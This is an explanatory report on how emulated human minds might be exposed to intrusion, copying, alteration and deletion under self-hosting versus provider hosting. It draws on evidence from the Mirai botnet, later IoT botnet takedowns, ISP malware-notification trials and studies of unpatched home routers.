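# Cybersecurity of Self-Hosted Minds and Minds Run by a Provider

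## Two ways to run a machine, and what a mind has to lose

An emulated mind is a person's mind run as software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain. Nobody has made one. In self-hosting, the owner or the mind itself would keep and maintain the computer that runs the mind. In managed hosting, a company, the provider, would run and maintain computers for many customers. People already choose between these arrangements for their email, photographs, websites and money, and both have a long history of break-ins. That history is the best available evidence on which arrangement would leave a mind more exposed to intrusion, copying, alteration and deletion.

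### Keeping a machine secure

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit, and a patch is a software change that removes the mistake. A patch protects a machine only once it is installed. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), a manual for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the work involved. Whoever is in charge of the machine has to know what software it runs, including the small libraries inside larger programs, and follow announcements of new flaws in that software. They then have to obtain the patch, confirm that nobody has tampered with it, test it, install it and often restart the machine. Afterwards, someone should check that the patch took effect and is still installed.

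Almost any of these steps can be delayed. A vendor may announce a flaw days, weeks or months before it has a patch ready, or may have stopped supporting the product and never release one. Meanwhile the danger usually grows, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the announcement. (Prompt patching doesn't help against zero-day attacks, in which attackers find a flaw before anyone else does.) Once a patch is available, testing it first gives attackers more time, but installing it untested risks an outage. Souppaya and Scarfone mention one class of safety-critical equipment whose manufacturers may require customers to delay patching because each update needs extensive testing and certification. The computer running an emulated mind could plausibly belong to that class, since an outage would be a gap in someone's life and a faulty patch might do worse.

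Besides patching the machine, someone must guard its logins, watch for intruders who get in anyway, and keep backups, preferably where an intruder on the main machine cannot reach them. Guarding the logins starts with the default credentials, the factory-set name and password that every unit of a model may share. Souppaya and Scarfone point out that restoring an old backup can bring back unpatched software along with the data, making the machine vulnerable again.

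### Who does the work

A self-hosting owner does all of this alone or pays someone else to do it. Souppaya and Scarfone write for organisations with technical staff, and find that many of them cannot keep up with patching. One of their recommendations is to use managed services where feasible, so that the vendor handles the patching.

How much a provider takes over depends on what the customer buys. The US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) describes three kinds of service. A customer who rents only infrastructure, meaning servers, storage and network, still maintains the operating system and programs, as they would on a machine at home. A customer who rents a platform supplies the program, and the provider maintains the operating system too. A customer who buys a finished service, such as email, maintains almost nothing.

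| Task | Self-hosted | Rented infrastructure | Finished service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the building and the hardware | Owner | Provider | Provider |
| Patch the operating system and programs | Owner | Customer | Provider |
| Guard the logins, decide who has access | Owner | Customer | Customer |
| Watch for intruders | Owner | Provider for its own machinery, customer for the rest | Mostly provider; customer for its own accounts |
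| Keep backups | Owner | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

Customers are responsible for their own logins under every kind of service. Providers run their customers' machines through management software that starts, stops, copies and resets them on command. These platforms "do what they're told", as NSA puts it, and nobody at the provider checks the order. Someone who stole a customer's login could therefore have a hosted mind deleted as easily as the customer could. Although a provider takes over much of the owner's work, NSA's *Top Ten Cloud Security Mitigation Strategies* attributes many breaches in the cloud (the industry's word for managed hosting) to customers who set up their own part wrongly.

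A provider's customers usually cannot test the security of the systems beneath the part they control, according to the NSA, though the provider may show them an outside assessor's findings. Many providers promise to look into a customer's resources only in particular circumstances, often with consent or notice, but the customer has little way to verify that promise.

### The mind as data

In a widely used description, the philosopher Anders Sandberg (2014, *Ethics of brain emulations*) defines brain emulation as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model of its physiology that is faithful enough to share the brain's internal causal structure. Sharing that structure is what separates an emulation from an imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary.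 The model can copy the diarist's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

Science is a long way from doing this for a human being. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapses (the connections between neurons) is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and human proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Work on small animals is further along. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a software replica of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, making a simulated body walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the replica could not form a memory because it had no rules for changing its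 own connections. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, notes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that nobody has managed to emulate the brain activity of even the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring is fully known.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simplified models of a mouse brain need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or one to two terabytes in all. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* gives a figure of around 86 billion neurons for the human brain. At the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, over a thousand times as much as the mouse's. This estimate is crude, and a faithful emulation might need much more detail. No household computer today has nearly that much memory, so self-hosting a human mind would require either much larger home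 machines or a much more compact model.

Anyone who wants to harm a living person's brain has to get close to it. An emulated person's memories, temperament and current thoughts would all be data, made up of the software and a state that changes from moment to moment. The computer could save that state to a disk and later use it to start the person again. In this sense, the software and the saved state would be the person's body. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Sandberg's point that "anybody with access to the system on which they are running" could erase or change such minds. They might have no control over the hardware that keeps them alive, and someone could copy them without their knowledge.

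Bartlomiej Chomanski, also a philosopher, makes this more exact with a definition from Nicholas Vrousalis. One party is vulnerable to another when it needs something in order to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. A mind whose only provider could switch it off at will meets all three conditions. Self-hosting removes the provider, though the mind would still need electricity, spare parts and other people's patches. Chomanski also considers consent important. An airline passenger's life depends on the crew, but few people object, because the passenger chose to fly. Someone who arranged for their own emulation and picked a provider would be in a similar position. If someone else created the mind and chose its machine, it would be more like a small child, though its dependence might never end.

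### What an intruder could do

Deletion is the most obvious harm. Sandberg, who used to run computer models of neural networks, told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that he switched off his office computer one evening and realised he was deleting one of them. A recent backup repairs a deletion, provided the intruder could not delete it too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that erasing an emulation that has other copies is at worst like damaging property, but that erasing the last copy should count as murder because it destroys irreplaceable knowledge and experience. Not everyone will accept the comparison to property, because philosophers disagree about whether a mind restarted from last week's file is the same person or a successor who remembers being that person, and on either view the restarted mind has no memory of the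 days since the backup.

Alteration means changing the mind and leaving it running. An intruder might edit a memory, weaken a loyalty, or feed the mind false surroundings. A backup repairs this only if somebody notices the change, which may be hard. Aycock, Somayaji and Sullins (2014) start from the observation that skilled intruders stay hidden on computers for long periods, so it is increasingly unrealistic to expect a machine to stay free of malicious software for good. Backups made before anyone notices would include the change. With a mind, unlike with ordinary data, the person best placed to spot the change is also the one who was changed.

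An intruder who copies a mind leaves the original intact and can run the duplicate. The economist Robin Hanson calls this mind theft. Backups protect against deletion, but they don't help here because nothing is missing, and each one is another copy that someone could steal. IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* includes a passage in which a writer named Seel compares an upload to money in a bank, since both are stored electronically and people trust institutions to protect them. But a bank can replace stolen money, while nobody can call back a stolen mind, and the copy would itself be someone under the thief's control.

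The theft of computing time is milder. The intruder leaves the mind's data alone and uses the processor for other work. The owner of an ordinary computer might notice that it had become slow, but an emulated mind would itself run slower, or stop, until someone removed the intruder, and a backup would not prevent this. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that brain emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can in practice keep control of their processors, but that its arrival is more likely to destabilise world politics if processing time is easy to steal.

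### Who would attack

Most attacks on the internet don't target anyone in particular. A program tries one address after another and breaks into any machine with a known vulnerability or an unchanged factory password. The program's operator often wants the machine itself rather than anything stored on it, and may add it to a botnet, a group of hijacked machines controlled together, such as the Mirai network of 2016. An owner who installs patches promptly and changes the factory passwords avoids most of these attacks, because the program moves on to easier machines.

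Being better defended than others does much less good against an attacker who wants a particular mind, because that attacker won't move on to an easier one. A blackmailer, a business rival or a former spouse can study the target, send a convincing message to whoever holds the login, and wait months for a flaw.

Managed hosting adds a threat from people inside the provider, since an engineer with access to the management system does not need to break in. Tripwire's *NSA releases cloud vulnerability guidance* notes that the NSA's list of threats includes some at the provider, as well as outsiders and the customer's own staff. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival, also raises the worry that a person's mind might run on a system controlled by someone who does not have that person's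 interests at heart.

A state can attack as an outsider, with more money and patience than most attackers. It can also use the law, by ordering a provider to hand over a customer's data or by sending officers to seize a computer from a house.

Self-hosting removes the provider's insiders and leaves the other three. It removes the insider threat altogether only if the mind controls its own machine. If the mind runs on a relative's computer, the relative replaces the company's employees as the insider.

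### Measuring exposure

Four measures make it possible to compare incidents as different as hijacked cameras and emptied bitcoin exchanges. One is the likelihood of compromise, which means the share of exposed machines that intruders get into over some period. Calculating it requires counting both the machines that were broken into and those that weren't, and break-ins are underreported. The NSA thinks breaches of hosted systems probably happen more often than the published cases suggest. Break-ins at home are presumably even harder to count, since many owners never notice them.

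Another measure is the time from when a flaw becomes public to when a given machine has the patch. It lets us compare the owner's diligence directly with the provider's.

A shared failure is a single flaw or stolen secret that exposes many systems at once. A provider's management system is an obvious place for one, because it reaches every customer's machine. Home devices can share a failure too. If a million cameras in separate houses have the same factory password, anyone who learns it can log in to all of them.

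The last question is whether the victim can undo the loss. A good backup can restore most of what people keep on computers today, and writers on security tend to treat recovery as the end of an incident. For a mind, recovery would reverse only deletion and the alterations somebody noticed. A break-in that a company could recover from in a week by restoring a server could, on a machine that held a person, leave a copy of that person permanently in someone else's hands.

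## Mirai and the botnets built on home devices

Mirai was a program that took over home devices by logging in with their factory passwords. It appeared in August 2016, and within weeks its operators controlled hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers, which they used to knock websites offline. The devices held little of value, but researchers measured the outbreak unusually well, and it is a good example of what can happen to machines that people plug in at home and then leave alone.

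### How Mirai spread

Mirai's source code appeared on a hacking forum at the end of September 2016. Antonakakis, April and colleagues used it in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* to work out how the program spread. An infected device picked internet addresses at random, skipping those on a built-in list, and checked whether the machine at each one accepted connections over Telnet, an old system for typing commands to a computer from a distance. If a machine did, the device tried ten logins chosen at random from a list of 62 pairs of user names and passwords. When a login worked, the device sent it and the machine's address to a report server.

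A separate program called the loader then logged in to the new machine, identified its processor type and installed a matching copy of Mirai. That copy deleted its own file, disguised its name in the list of running programs, and shut down rival malware and the services others could use to log in. The machine then scanned for more devices to infect while waiting for instructions from a command server.

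Since the file was gone, Mirai existed only in the device's working memory, and restarting the device removed it. But the password was still the same, so the next scan to reach the device could infect it again.

### Counting the infections

Antonakakis and colleagues tracked the outbreak with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that no machine uses. Most traffic to such addresses is scanning. Mirai's scans were easy to recognise because every request to open a connection carries a 32-bit number, which is normally random, and Mirai always set it equal to the address it was contacting. The telescope received 370 billion packets over seven months, and 116 billion of them had this match, compared with about 86 expected by chance.

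These packets came from 55 million addresses, but the botnet had fewer devices than that because a home's internet address changes from time to time. Antonakakis and colleagues therefore measured its size by counting how many devices were scanning at the start of each hour.

The outbreak began on 1 August 2016 with about two hours of scanning from one address at a hosting company. The botnet emerged about 40 minutes later and had 834 devices within a minute, 11,000 within ten minutes and nearly 65,000 within 20 hours. Early on, infections doubled about every 76 minutes. Some older worms that spread between ordinary computers were much faster, such as Blaster, which doubled every nine minutes. The researchers suggest Mirai may have spread more slowly because home devices are less powerful, because guessing passwords often fails, or because the loader couldn't keep up.

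The botnet held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices during September and peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November. By then other people were running their own versions of Mirai, and one version had begun to exploit a software flaw in home routers, causing an outage at Deutsche Telekom. Factory passwords therefore don't explain the peak. By late February 2017 about 100,000 infected devices remained.

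The researchers identified devices from the text a machine sends to anyone who connects to it, which worked for less than a third of the samples. Most of the identified devices were security cameras, video recorders and routers. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had about two fifths of the infections in September.

Most of the infected machines were in homes. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) traced the addresses that sent Mirai's scans between January 2016 and April 2018, and found 88% of them on home broadband networks and only 0.2% at hosting companies. Mirai looked for cameras and recorders, and hosting companies have few of those, so these figures don't measure how much safer a hosted machine was. A fair comparison would need the number of home and hosted machines that Mirai could have reached, which nobody has.

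### Factory passwords

The original version of Mirai exploited no software flaw. It logged in with a valid user name and password, so a fully patched camera that still had its factory password was as exposed as an unpatched one. Missing patches did matter in the router attack in November.

The published code contained 46 different passwords. Some were generic, such as "12345" and "password". Others belonged to particular products, such as "vizxv", which the researchers traced to cameras made by the Chinese company Dahua. Anyone who knew that password could log in to every camera of this kind that still used it and was reachable over Telnet. Self-hosting did not spread the risk, because the owners had all bought from the same few makers.

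Owners could have kept the original Mirai out by changing the password, if the device allowed it. But many of these devices have no screen or obvious settings page, and an owner might not know that a camera has a login. The manufacturers chose to give many units the same password and to leave Telnet on. Antonakakis and colleagues conclude that the market shares and design decisions of a handful of manufacturers strongly influenced which devices Mirai infected. They recommend a random password for each unit, network services that are off by default, and automatic updates. Random passwords alone would have stopped the original Mirai without any effort from owners, though the researchers expected attackers to exploit software flaws next.

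### Who paid for the attacks

Mirai's operators used it for denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send so much traffic to a target that it cannot serve its real visitors. On 21 September 2016 they sent 623 gigabits per second at the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who investigates cybercrime. They also attacked OVH, a French hosting company. On 21 October another group of Mirai operators attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites' addresses, and many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting PlayStation's game servers, which relied on Dyn, and disrupted the other sites by accident. In the five months from late September they recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets, many of them connected with online games.

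The owners of the infected devices hardly suffered. According to Krebs on Security (2018), the person who attacked Krebs's site had paid a few hundred dollars to use about 24,000 devices. The attack took the site offline for nearly four days. Akamai, which had been protecting the site for free, stopped because the traffic was hurting its paying customers, and later estimated that continuing would have cost millions of dollars. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley put the cost to the device owners at about $13.50 each. The infected devices used hardly any additional electricity, so nearly all of that is the price of extra internet traffic. Even $13.50 is probably too high, because most households pay a flat rate for internet access.

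A camera infected with Mirai kept working, so its owner had little reason to suspect anything and almost nothing to gain from fixing it. *Security Economics of the Internet of Things* (Schneier on Security, 2016) compares the situation to pollution. The buyer has a cheap device that works, the seller has moved on to newer models, and the damage falls on a stranger. The essay concludes that the market will not solve this and that governments must set security rules or let victims sue manufacturers.

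One reader of the essay fairly objected that owners should care, since a stranger who can use a camera to attack a website can also use it to reach private data. Mirai's operators controlled the devices and mostly chose to send traffic with them. Antonakakis and colleagues warned that later malware could use cameras for extortion and home storage for mining bitcoin. If the machine ran an emulated mind, the mind itself would be the victim, which is one reason to doubt that it would be as careless as the owners of these devices.

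### Telling owners, and cutting them off

A broadband company can tell which customers have an infected device, but usually not which device is infected. Çetin and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology and two Japanese institutions, worked with a European broadband company to test whether telling customers helped get their devices cleaned up. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The company told the first group nothing for 14 days and emailed instructions to the second. It emailed the third group too, but also put them in quarantine. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved websites, including banks and sources of clean-up tools, until they reported what they had done, asked staff to release them, or had waited 30 days.

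| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told nothing | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

The researchers counted a customer as clean only if they saw no further sign of infection for 21 days. Quarantining customers worked better than not notifying them, although the groups were small and the p-value (0.036) was not far below the usual 0.05 threshold. Email made no measurable difference. When the researchers later telephoned customers, only half of those in the email group remembered getting the message.

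Surprisingly, three quarters of the customers who heard nothing also became clean. This must be partly because people switch devices off, which removes Mirai. More than a third of the infections in that group disappeared within an hour. Among the same company's business customers, who also heard nothing, fewer than 60% became clean and the median infection lasted 198 hours. Çetin and colleagues suspect that businesses leave their equipment on. A computer that ran a mind would also be left on, since switching it off would interrupt someone's life.

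Restarting a device probably did not keep it clean for long. In their laboratory, the researchers infected seven devices, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. Each restart removed Mirai, but six of the seven devices were reinfected, after average times from two minutes for a router to 47 minutes for a storage box. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for the 48 hours of the test because its manufacturer had taken the simple precaution of blocking all logins for half an hour after a wrong password.

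Real customers' devices did much better than the laboratory devices. Of 97 customers whom the company had quarantined earlier, only five were reinfected in five months of observation. Some may have left the device unplugged, or reset their router in a way that hid the device from the internet. But customers who had received no warning also mostly stayed clean for weeks, and Çetin and colleagues say they have no satisfactory explanation.

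Few of the customers understood the problem well. About a third of those in quarantine ran a virus scanner on their PC, which could not have removed Mirai from a camera. Around 40% disconnected a device, which works even if the owner doesn't know why. One customer claimed to have thrown the device away, which the owner of a machine with a person running on it could hardly do.

*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reports a second trial, run in the Netherlands in 2019. The researchers assigned 177 infected customers to similar groups and interviewed 95 of them about what they had done and why. Of those interviewed, 90% of the quarantined customers had clean devices after two weeks, compared with 23 of the 45 who had heard nothing. A mail server fault left only 16 people in the email group, too few to say much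 about. Half of the quarantined customers who had read the message said they acted simply to get their internet connection back. Among everyone the company had notified, only 22% gave a reason that involved other people. The quarantine seems to have worked because it made the infection a problem for the device's owner.

About a third of the people interviewed in this trial thought the infected machine was their Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists. A new version of Mirai was exploiting a flaw in Domoticz, a free program for controlling lights and heating that people often run on a Raspberry Pi. The program's developers released a fixed version on 9 May 2019, but infections peaked during the trial, which ran through May and June. These owners had set up their own server and presumably knew more about computers than the average buyer of a security camera. In this case the problem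 was a missing patch, and some owners found and installed the update without anyone telling them to.

### The botnets of 2026

Home-device botnets are now much larger. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany took down the servers behind four of them, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had compromised more than three million devices (Krebs on Security, 2026). Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second (Tarre, 2026, *US-led raid disrupts record DDoS botnets worldwide*), nearly fifty times the traffic that hit Krebs in 2016. Hackread's *Global Police Strike Dismantles Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid, and Mossad Botnet Networks* adds that Aisuru alone had issued over 200,000 attack commands and that the operators rented the botnets to other criminals.

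Botnets are now used for residential proxy services as well as attacks. These services rent out home internet connections so that a customer's traffic appears to come from an ordinary household. The customer may be breaking into accounts, faking views of advertisements or collecting web pages for an AI project. Some households join knowingly, but many have bought a cheap TV box with the proxy software already on it. In July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of web domains belonging to one of these services, NetNut, and said the company behind it ran Popa, a botnet of TV boxes, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

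Proxy software can also let intruders further into a home. A home router normally stops strangers from contacting the devices behind it. Kimwolf's operators got past this protection by exploiting a flaw in many proxy services that let them reach other devices on a home network through a TV box. They infected millions of boxes very quickly. Synthient, a company that tracks proxy services, published an account of the method in January 2026. Dozens of the services then fixed the flaw, without any action by the boxes' owners, and Kimwolf broke up into much smaller botnets.

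In late October 2026, Google and several partners took down the servers of XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices, mostly TV boxes. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes "with high confidence" that the manufacturer, Videostrong Technology of China, deliberately built a backdoor and sold access to criminals. Google requires makers of Android devices to pass security tests. Videostrong evaded these tests by having the malicious software load when the buyer first switched the box on.

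The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) reports that the security company TrendAI counted 1,472,554 infected devices in 206 models between June and October. They included TV boxes, karaoke machines and some devices for remote medical care. Google expects the operation to cut criminals off from at least 10 million more infected devices, because it also took down servers of Videostrong's customers, who spread their software in other ways too.

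XCPE's operators could install programs without the owner's knowledge, see what was on the screen and map the home network. Google saw them take live screenshots, send keystrokes and copy account details. Most of the software they loaded rented out connections or faked advertising views, so strangers still bore much of the harm, but owners also had their data taken. The backdoor is still in the boxes and owners cannot remove it, although it has lost contact with its servers.

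### What ten years changed

In 2016 an owner could keep Mirai out by changing a password, and could clear an infection by unplugging the device. Neither step would have helped the buyer of a Videostrong box. The buyer might have done some research first, since Krebs on Security reports that MECOOL, one of the infected brands, became popular after a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers endorsed it.

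This adds another kind of insider that a self-hosted mind would have to worry about. Keeping the machine at home excludes a hosting provider's employees, but the owner still has to trust whoever built the machine and wrote its firmware, the basic software preinstalled on it. A dishonest manufacturer can reach every unit it has sold, much as a dishonest engineer at a provider can reach every customer. Providers also buy hardware and could be deceived in the same way, but unlike most households, they have staff who could inspect it before use.

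The people who do the repairs have changed less. Broadband companies, governments, Google and security researchers have dealt with most of these botnets from the outside, usually by seizing the servers that control them. This can disable a million infections in a week, but the machines stay in people's homes with the same weaknesses. A seizure would also come too late to protect a mind that an intruder had already copied.

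The takedowns have not ended the attacks. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites, stopped 18.2 million attacks of one common type between July and September 2026, a rise of 38%, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). The count overstates the growth in harm, because attackers had moved to shorter, more frequent bursts (Cloudflare, 2026) and very large attacks had become rarer. The traffic also no longer comes only from home devices. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reports that hijacked cloud servers, which sit in providers' data centres, have made attacks more intense.

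## Why home routers stay unpatched

A self-hosted mind would probably sit behind a home router, and an intruder who controlled the router could redirect the mind's traffic or expose its machine to connections from the internet. Most routers run Linux and other free software, in which people find new flaws every week. The maker has to release a patch for each model, and then the owner or the router itself has to install it. Meanwhile, attackers need less and less time to turn an announced flaw into an attack.

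### One flaw in fifteen models

In 2017 a researcher reported a flaw in four versions of Netgear's DGN2200 router. In *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026) traced what had happened to every model that seemed to have the flaw. They identified 15 such models by combining those in the original report, those in Netgear's announcement, and those they could attack themselves.

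| What happened | Models |
|---|---|
| Netgear issued a patch | 1 |
| Netgear acknowledged the flaw but no longer supported the model | 6 |
| Netgear said the model was not vulnerable | 2 |
| Netgear said the model did not exist | 1 |
| Neither the researcher nor Netgear mentioned the model | 5 |

Netgear may have been right about the three models it disputed, but 11 other models were vulnerable and never got a patch. Owners of the five that nobody mentioned were worst off, because if they had looked up Netgear's announcement, they would have concluded that their router was safe, while anyone could download a working attack and try it on those routers.

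### Models that never get a patch

To find out how common this is, Tay and colleagues ran firmware from eight makers in an emulator, a program that imitates a device's hardware. They tried 54 published attacks on 3,569 firmware versions, covering 566 models of router and camera. At least one attack worked on 312 of the models. For 290 models, they found a flaw not publicly linked to that model, and 181 of these were still vulnerable with the newest firmware installed. An internet search found about 1.04 million active devices of those 181 models.

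An emulated router can crash in ways that a real one would not. When the researchers checked 60 of their 422 new combinations of model and attack by hand, they confirmed 47. Nine of the other 13 were crashes caused by a different flaw. The count of active devices is probably too low, because most home devices don't show up in an internet search.

Many of these gaps exist because makers reuse code. In February 2024 someone published a flaw in the Asus RT-AC68U, which, according to Tay and colleagues, Asus had stopped supporting. The RT-AC58U had almost the same code and received updates until December 2024, but it still had the flaw. In another case, D-Link announced a patch for one of its cameras, but the patched version was not on its website, and the newest version there was still vulnerable.

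*Home Router Security Report 2022* (vom Dorp and Helmke, 2022), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, examined 122 models on sale in Europe from seven makers and found that 27 had gone more than a year without new firmware. *Home Router Security Report 2020* (Weidenbach and vom Dorp, 2020) had found 46 out of 127, though part of the improvement may be because makers became better at removing old models from their websites. At five of the makers in 2022, at least half of the models had received an update within about the previous four months. At the other two, the median time since the last update was over 500 days. One router that sold for less than €30 had received an update six days before the audit, so makers can evidently afford to patch cheap models.

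A recent update can still contain old software. More than 70% of the Linux kernels (the core of the operating system) that vom Dorp and Helmke found were versions that Linux's developers no longer supported. The researchers could also crack a weak built-in password on about 10% of the devices. *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (2022) reports that makers of household devices in general sent out updates that still contained publicly known flaws.

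The 2022 audit left out routers supplied by internet providers because the institute could not get their firmware in time. Its results therefore cover only routers that people buy for themselves, and don't show whether the ones providers choose are any better.

### After support ends

Makers stop writing patches for a model after some years, but the router keeps working. Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers* says people often keep a router for six, eight or even ten years. Hui Jun Tay, who led the university's study, points out that no "giant warning label" appears when support ends.

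About 1.88 million of the vulnerable devices that Tay and colleagues found online belonged to models that were out of support, compared with 60,800 that makers still supported. End of support is also the reason makers usually give for not patching a flaw they have acknowledged, but it can't be the whole explanation, because 139 of the 312 vulnerable models were still in support when the attack became public. For 109 of those, the maker neither announced the flaw nor fixed it.

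Customers who get their router from an internet provider can have the same problem. Which?'s *Millions of people in the UK at risk of using unsecure routers* (2021) criticised providers for leaving customers with old, unsupported equipment, and estimated that up to 2.4 million UK adults had gone five years without a new router.

An emulated mind might live for many decades and would outlast the support period of any machine it ran on. A self-hosting owner would have to track when support ended for both the computer and the router, buy replacements, and move the mind to each new computer. Every move would mean copying the mind and securely erasing the old copy.

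### What owners do

Owners often don't install patches that are available. ISPreview's *Survey Claims UK Internet Users Leave Broadband Routers Open to Hackers* (2024) reports that 89% of 3,045 people surveyed by Broadband Genie, a price comparison site, had never updated their router, and 86% had never changed its administrator password. When the survey was repeated with 3,242 people in 2025, the figures were 84% and 81%, according to Stahie's *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?* (2025), a post on the blog of the security company Bitdefender. McAfee, another security company, supported the repeat survey, according to ISPreview's *Survey Claims Half of UK Broadband Users Leave Routers Open to Cyberattack* (2025). Both companies sell protection against the dangers of neglected routers. The figures also overstate the neglect, because routers supplied by internet providers often update themselves without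 the customer noticing.

*Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes* (Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, 2025) found more careful owners in a 2023 survey of 392 people, most of them in mainland China. Among those who had set up their own router, 86% of Chinese-language respondents and 79% of English-language respondents had changed the administrator password. The researchers recruited through friends and friends of friends, and over 40% of participants had studied or worked in information technology, so the sample probably knew more about routers than the public does.

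Even these people were wary of updates. Ye and colleagues showed them a picture of a router offering new firmware during first set-up and asked what they would do. Among those who never updated their router or didn't know about updates, 41% of the Chinese group and 23% of the English group would have pressed "Cancel". Among those who said they always updated when notified, about a third of the Chinese group and about a fifth of the English group would have cancelled or closed the page. They may have wanted to get online, since many participants said they accept the default settings to start using new equipment quickly.

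As a result, a very large number of routers can still have flaws that the maker fixed long ago. *Characterising attacks targeting low-cost routers* (2020) looked at routers made by MikroTik, which had released 138 stable versions of its software since 2011. Updating would have fixed all 22 known flaws, but the study estimated that more than two million routers were still vulnerable to most of them.

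### Old flaws in current attacks

Attackers still try flaws that are many years old. *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Zscaler, a security company, blocked 7.4 million malware transactions involving connected devices between September 2025 and August 2026. The two device types are routers and cameras. Some of the traffic targeted a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers. *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic* (Geller, 2026) describes an October report involving Netgear and Bitdefender, which found that known flaws with available patches are by far the biggest risk to connected devices.

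These figures come from vendors and need careful interpretation. Zscaler counted the attempted attacks it blocked against its own customers. A program can try an old flaw on millions of addresses with almost no effort, so attempts to exploit it may continue even when few devices still have it. Netgear makes routers and benefits from a finding that blames owners for not installing its patches, but Tay and colleagues found many Netgear models that had no patch to install.

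### Routers that the provider manages

Many internet providers keep control of the routers they supply through a protocol called CWMP, or TR-069, which lets them change settings and install firmware remotely. The provider's staff can send a patch to every customer's router within days, even if the customers don't know the flaw exists. The provider still depends on the maker to write the patch, but a company that buys hundreds of thousands of routers has more leverage to demand one than a single household does.

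Some internet providers have the means to patch their customers' routers but don't use them. *Watching the Weak Link into Your Home* (2020) recorded the management traffic of ten households in Western Europe for a year. Makers released updates for three of the router models that year, but none of the five providers installed them. Two owners installed the updates themselves, 4 and 20 days after release, and the third router was still unpatched ten months later. Ten households are too few to show how providers behave in general.

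Remote management also gives attackers a way in. On 26 November 2016, a new version of Mirai began attacking routers through a flaw in how they handled CWMP, a remote management protocol, and about 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's customers lost their connections. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* describes these routers as compromised, but also explains that the program was faulty and knocked them offline while trying to take them over. Daniel Kaye, who wrote the program, told a German court that he had meant only to add the routers to his botnet, not to stop them working. The attack also affected thousands of routers belonging to customers of TalkTalk, a British provider. The customers had not been careless, since the provider had chosen the router and how it was managed.

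A worse attack hit a US provider between 25 and 27 October 2023. It left more than 600,000 routers permanently unable to start, so the provider had to replace them. Black Lotus Labs, the security research group of the network company Lumen, concluded in 2024 that the attackers had deliberately installed destructive firmware. The attack affected only that provider's network, which suggests that the attackers exploited something particular to it. But Black Lotus Labs could not establish how they got in, so the case does not prove that the management system was to blame.

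Central management speeds up patching by letting a provider update every router with one command, but an intruder who can issue that command can install malicious firmware on all of them. A provider also tends to buy only a few models, so an attack that works on one customer's router will probably work on a large share of the others. People who buy their own routers use a wider range of models, although Mirai showed that this variety does not always protect them.

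The US provider could recover by sending its customers new routers, because a router holds nothing that its owner can't replace. If a provider of hosted minds suffered the same attack, recovery would depend on backups that the provider's own management system could not reach.

### Automatic updates

A router can also update itself without an internet provider's help. It checks the maker's server for new firmware, or the maker sends it. The router then installs the firmware and restarts, usually when nobody is using the connection. Bursztein argues this is the only reasonable option for devices that people set up once and forget. Ye and colleagues recommend making automatic updates the default and letting owners turn them off if they have a specific reason.

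The evidence that automatic updates shorten exposure on home routers is mostly indirect. One company told the website Router Security, for its page *Self-Updating Firmware*, that it releases firmware every six weeks and sends each release to its routers over a few days. That is much faster than the household in the European study that went ten months without a patch, but only somewhat faster than the owner who took four days. The figures also come from the company itself. Comparing similar routers with and without automatic updates would be a proper test, but such comparisons are hard to find.

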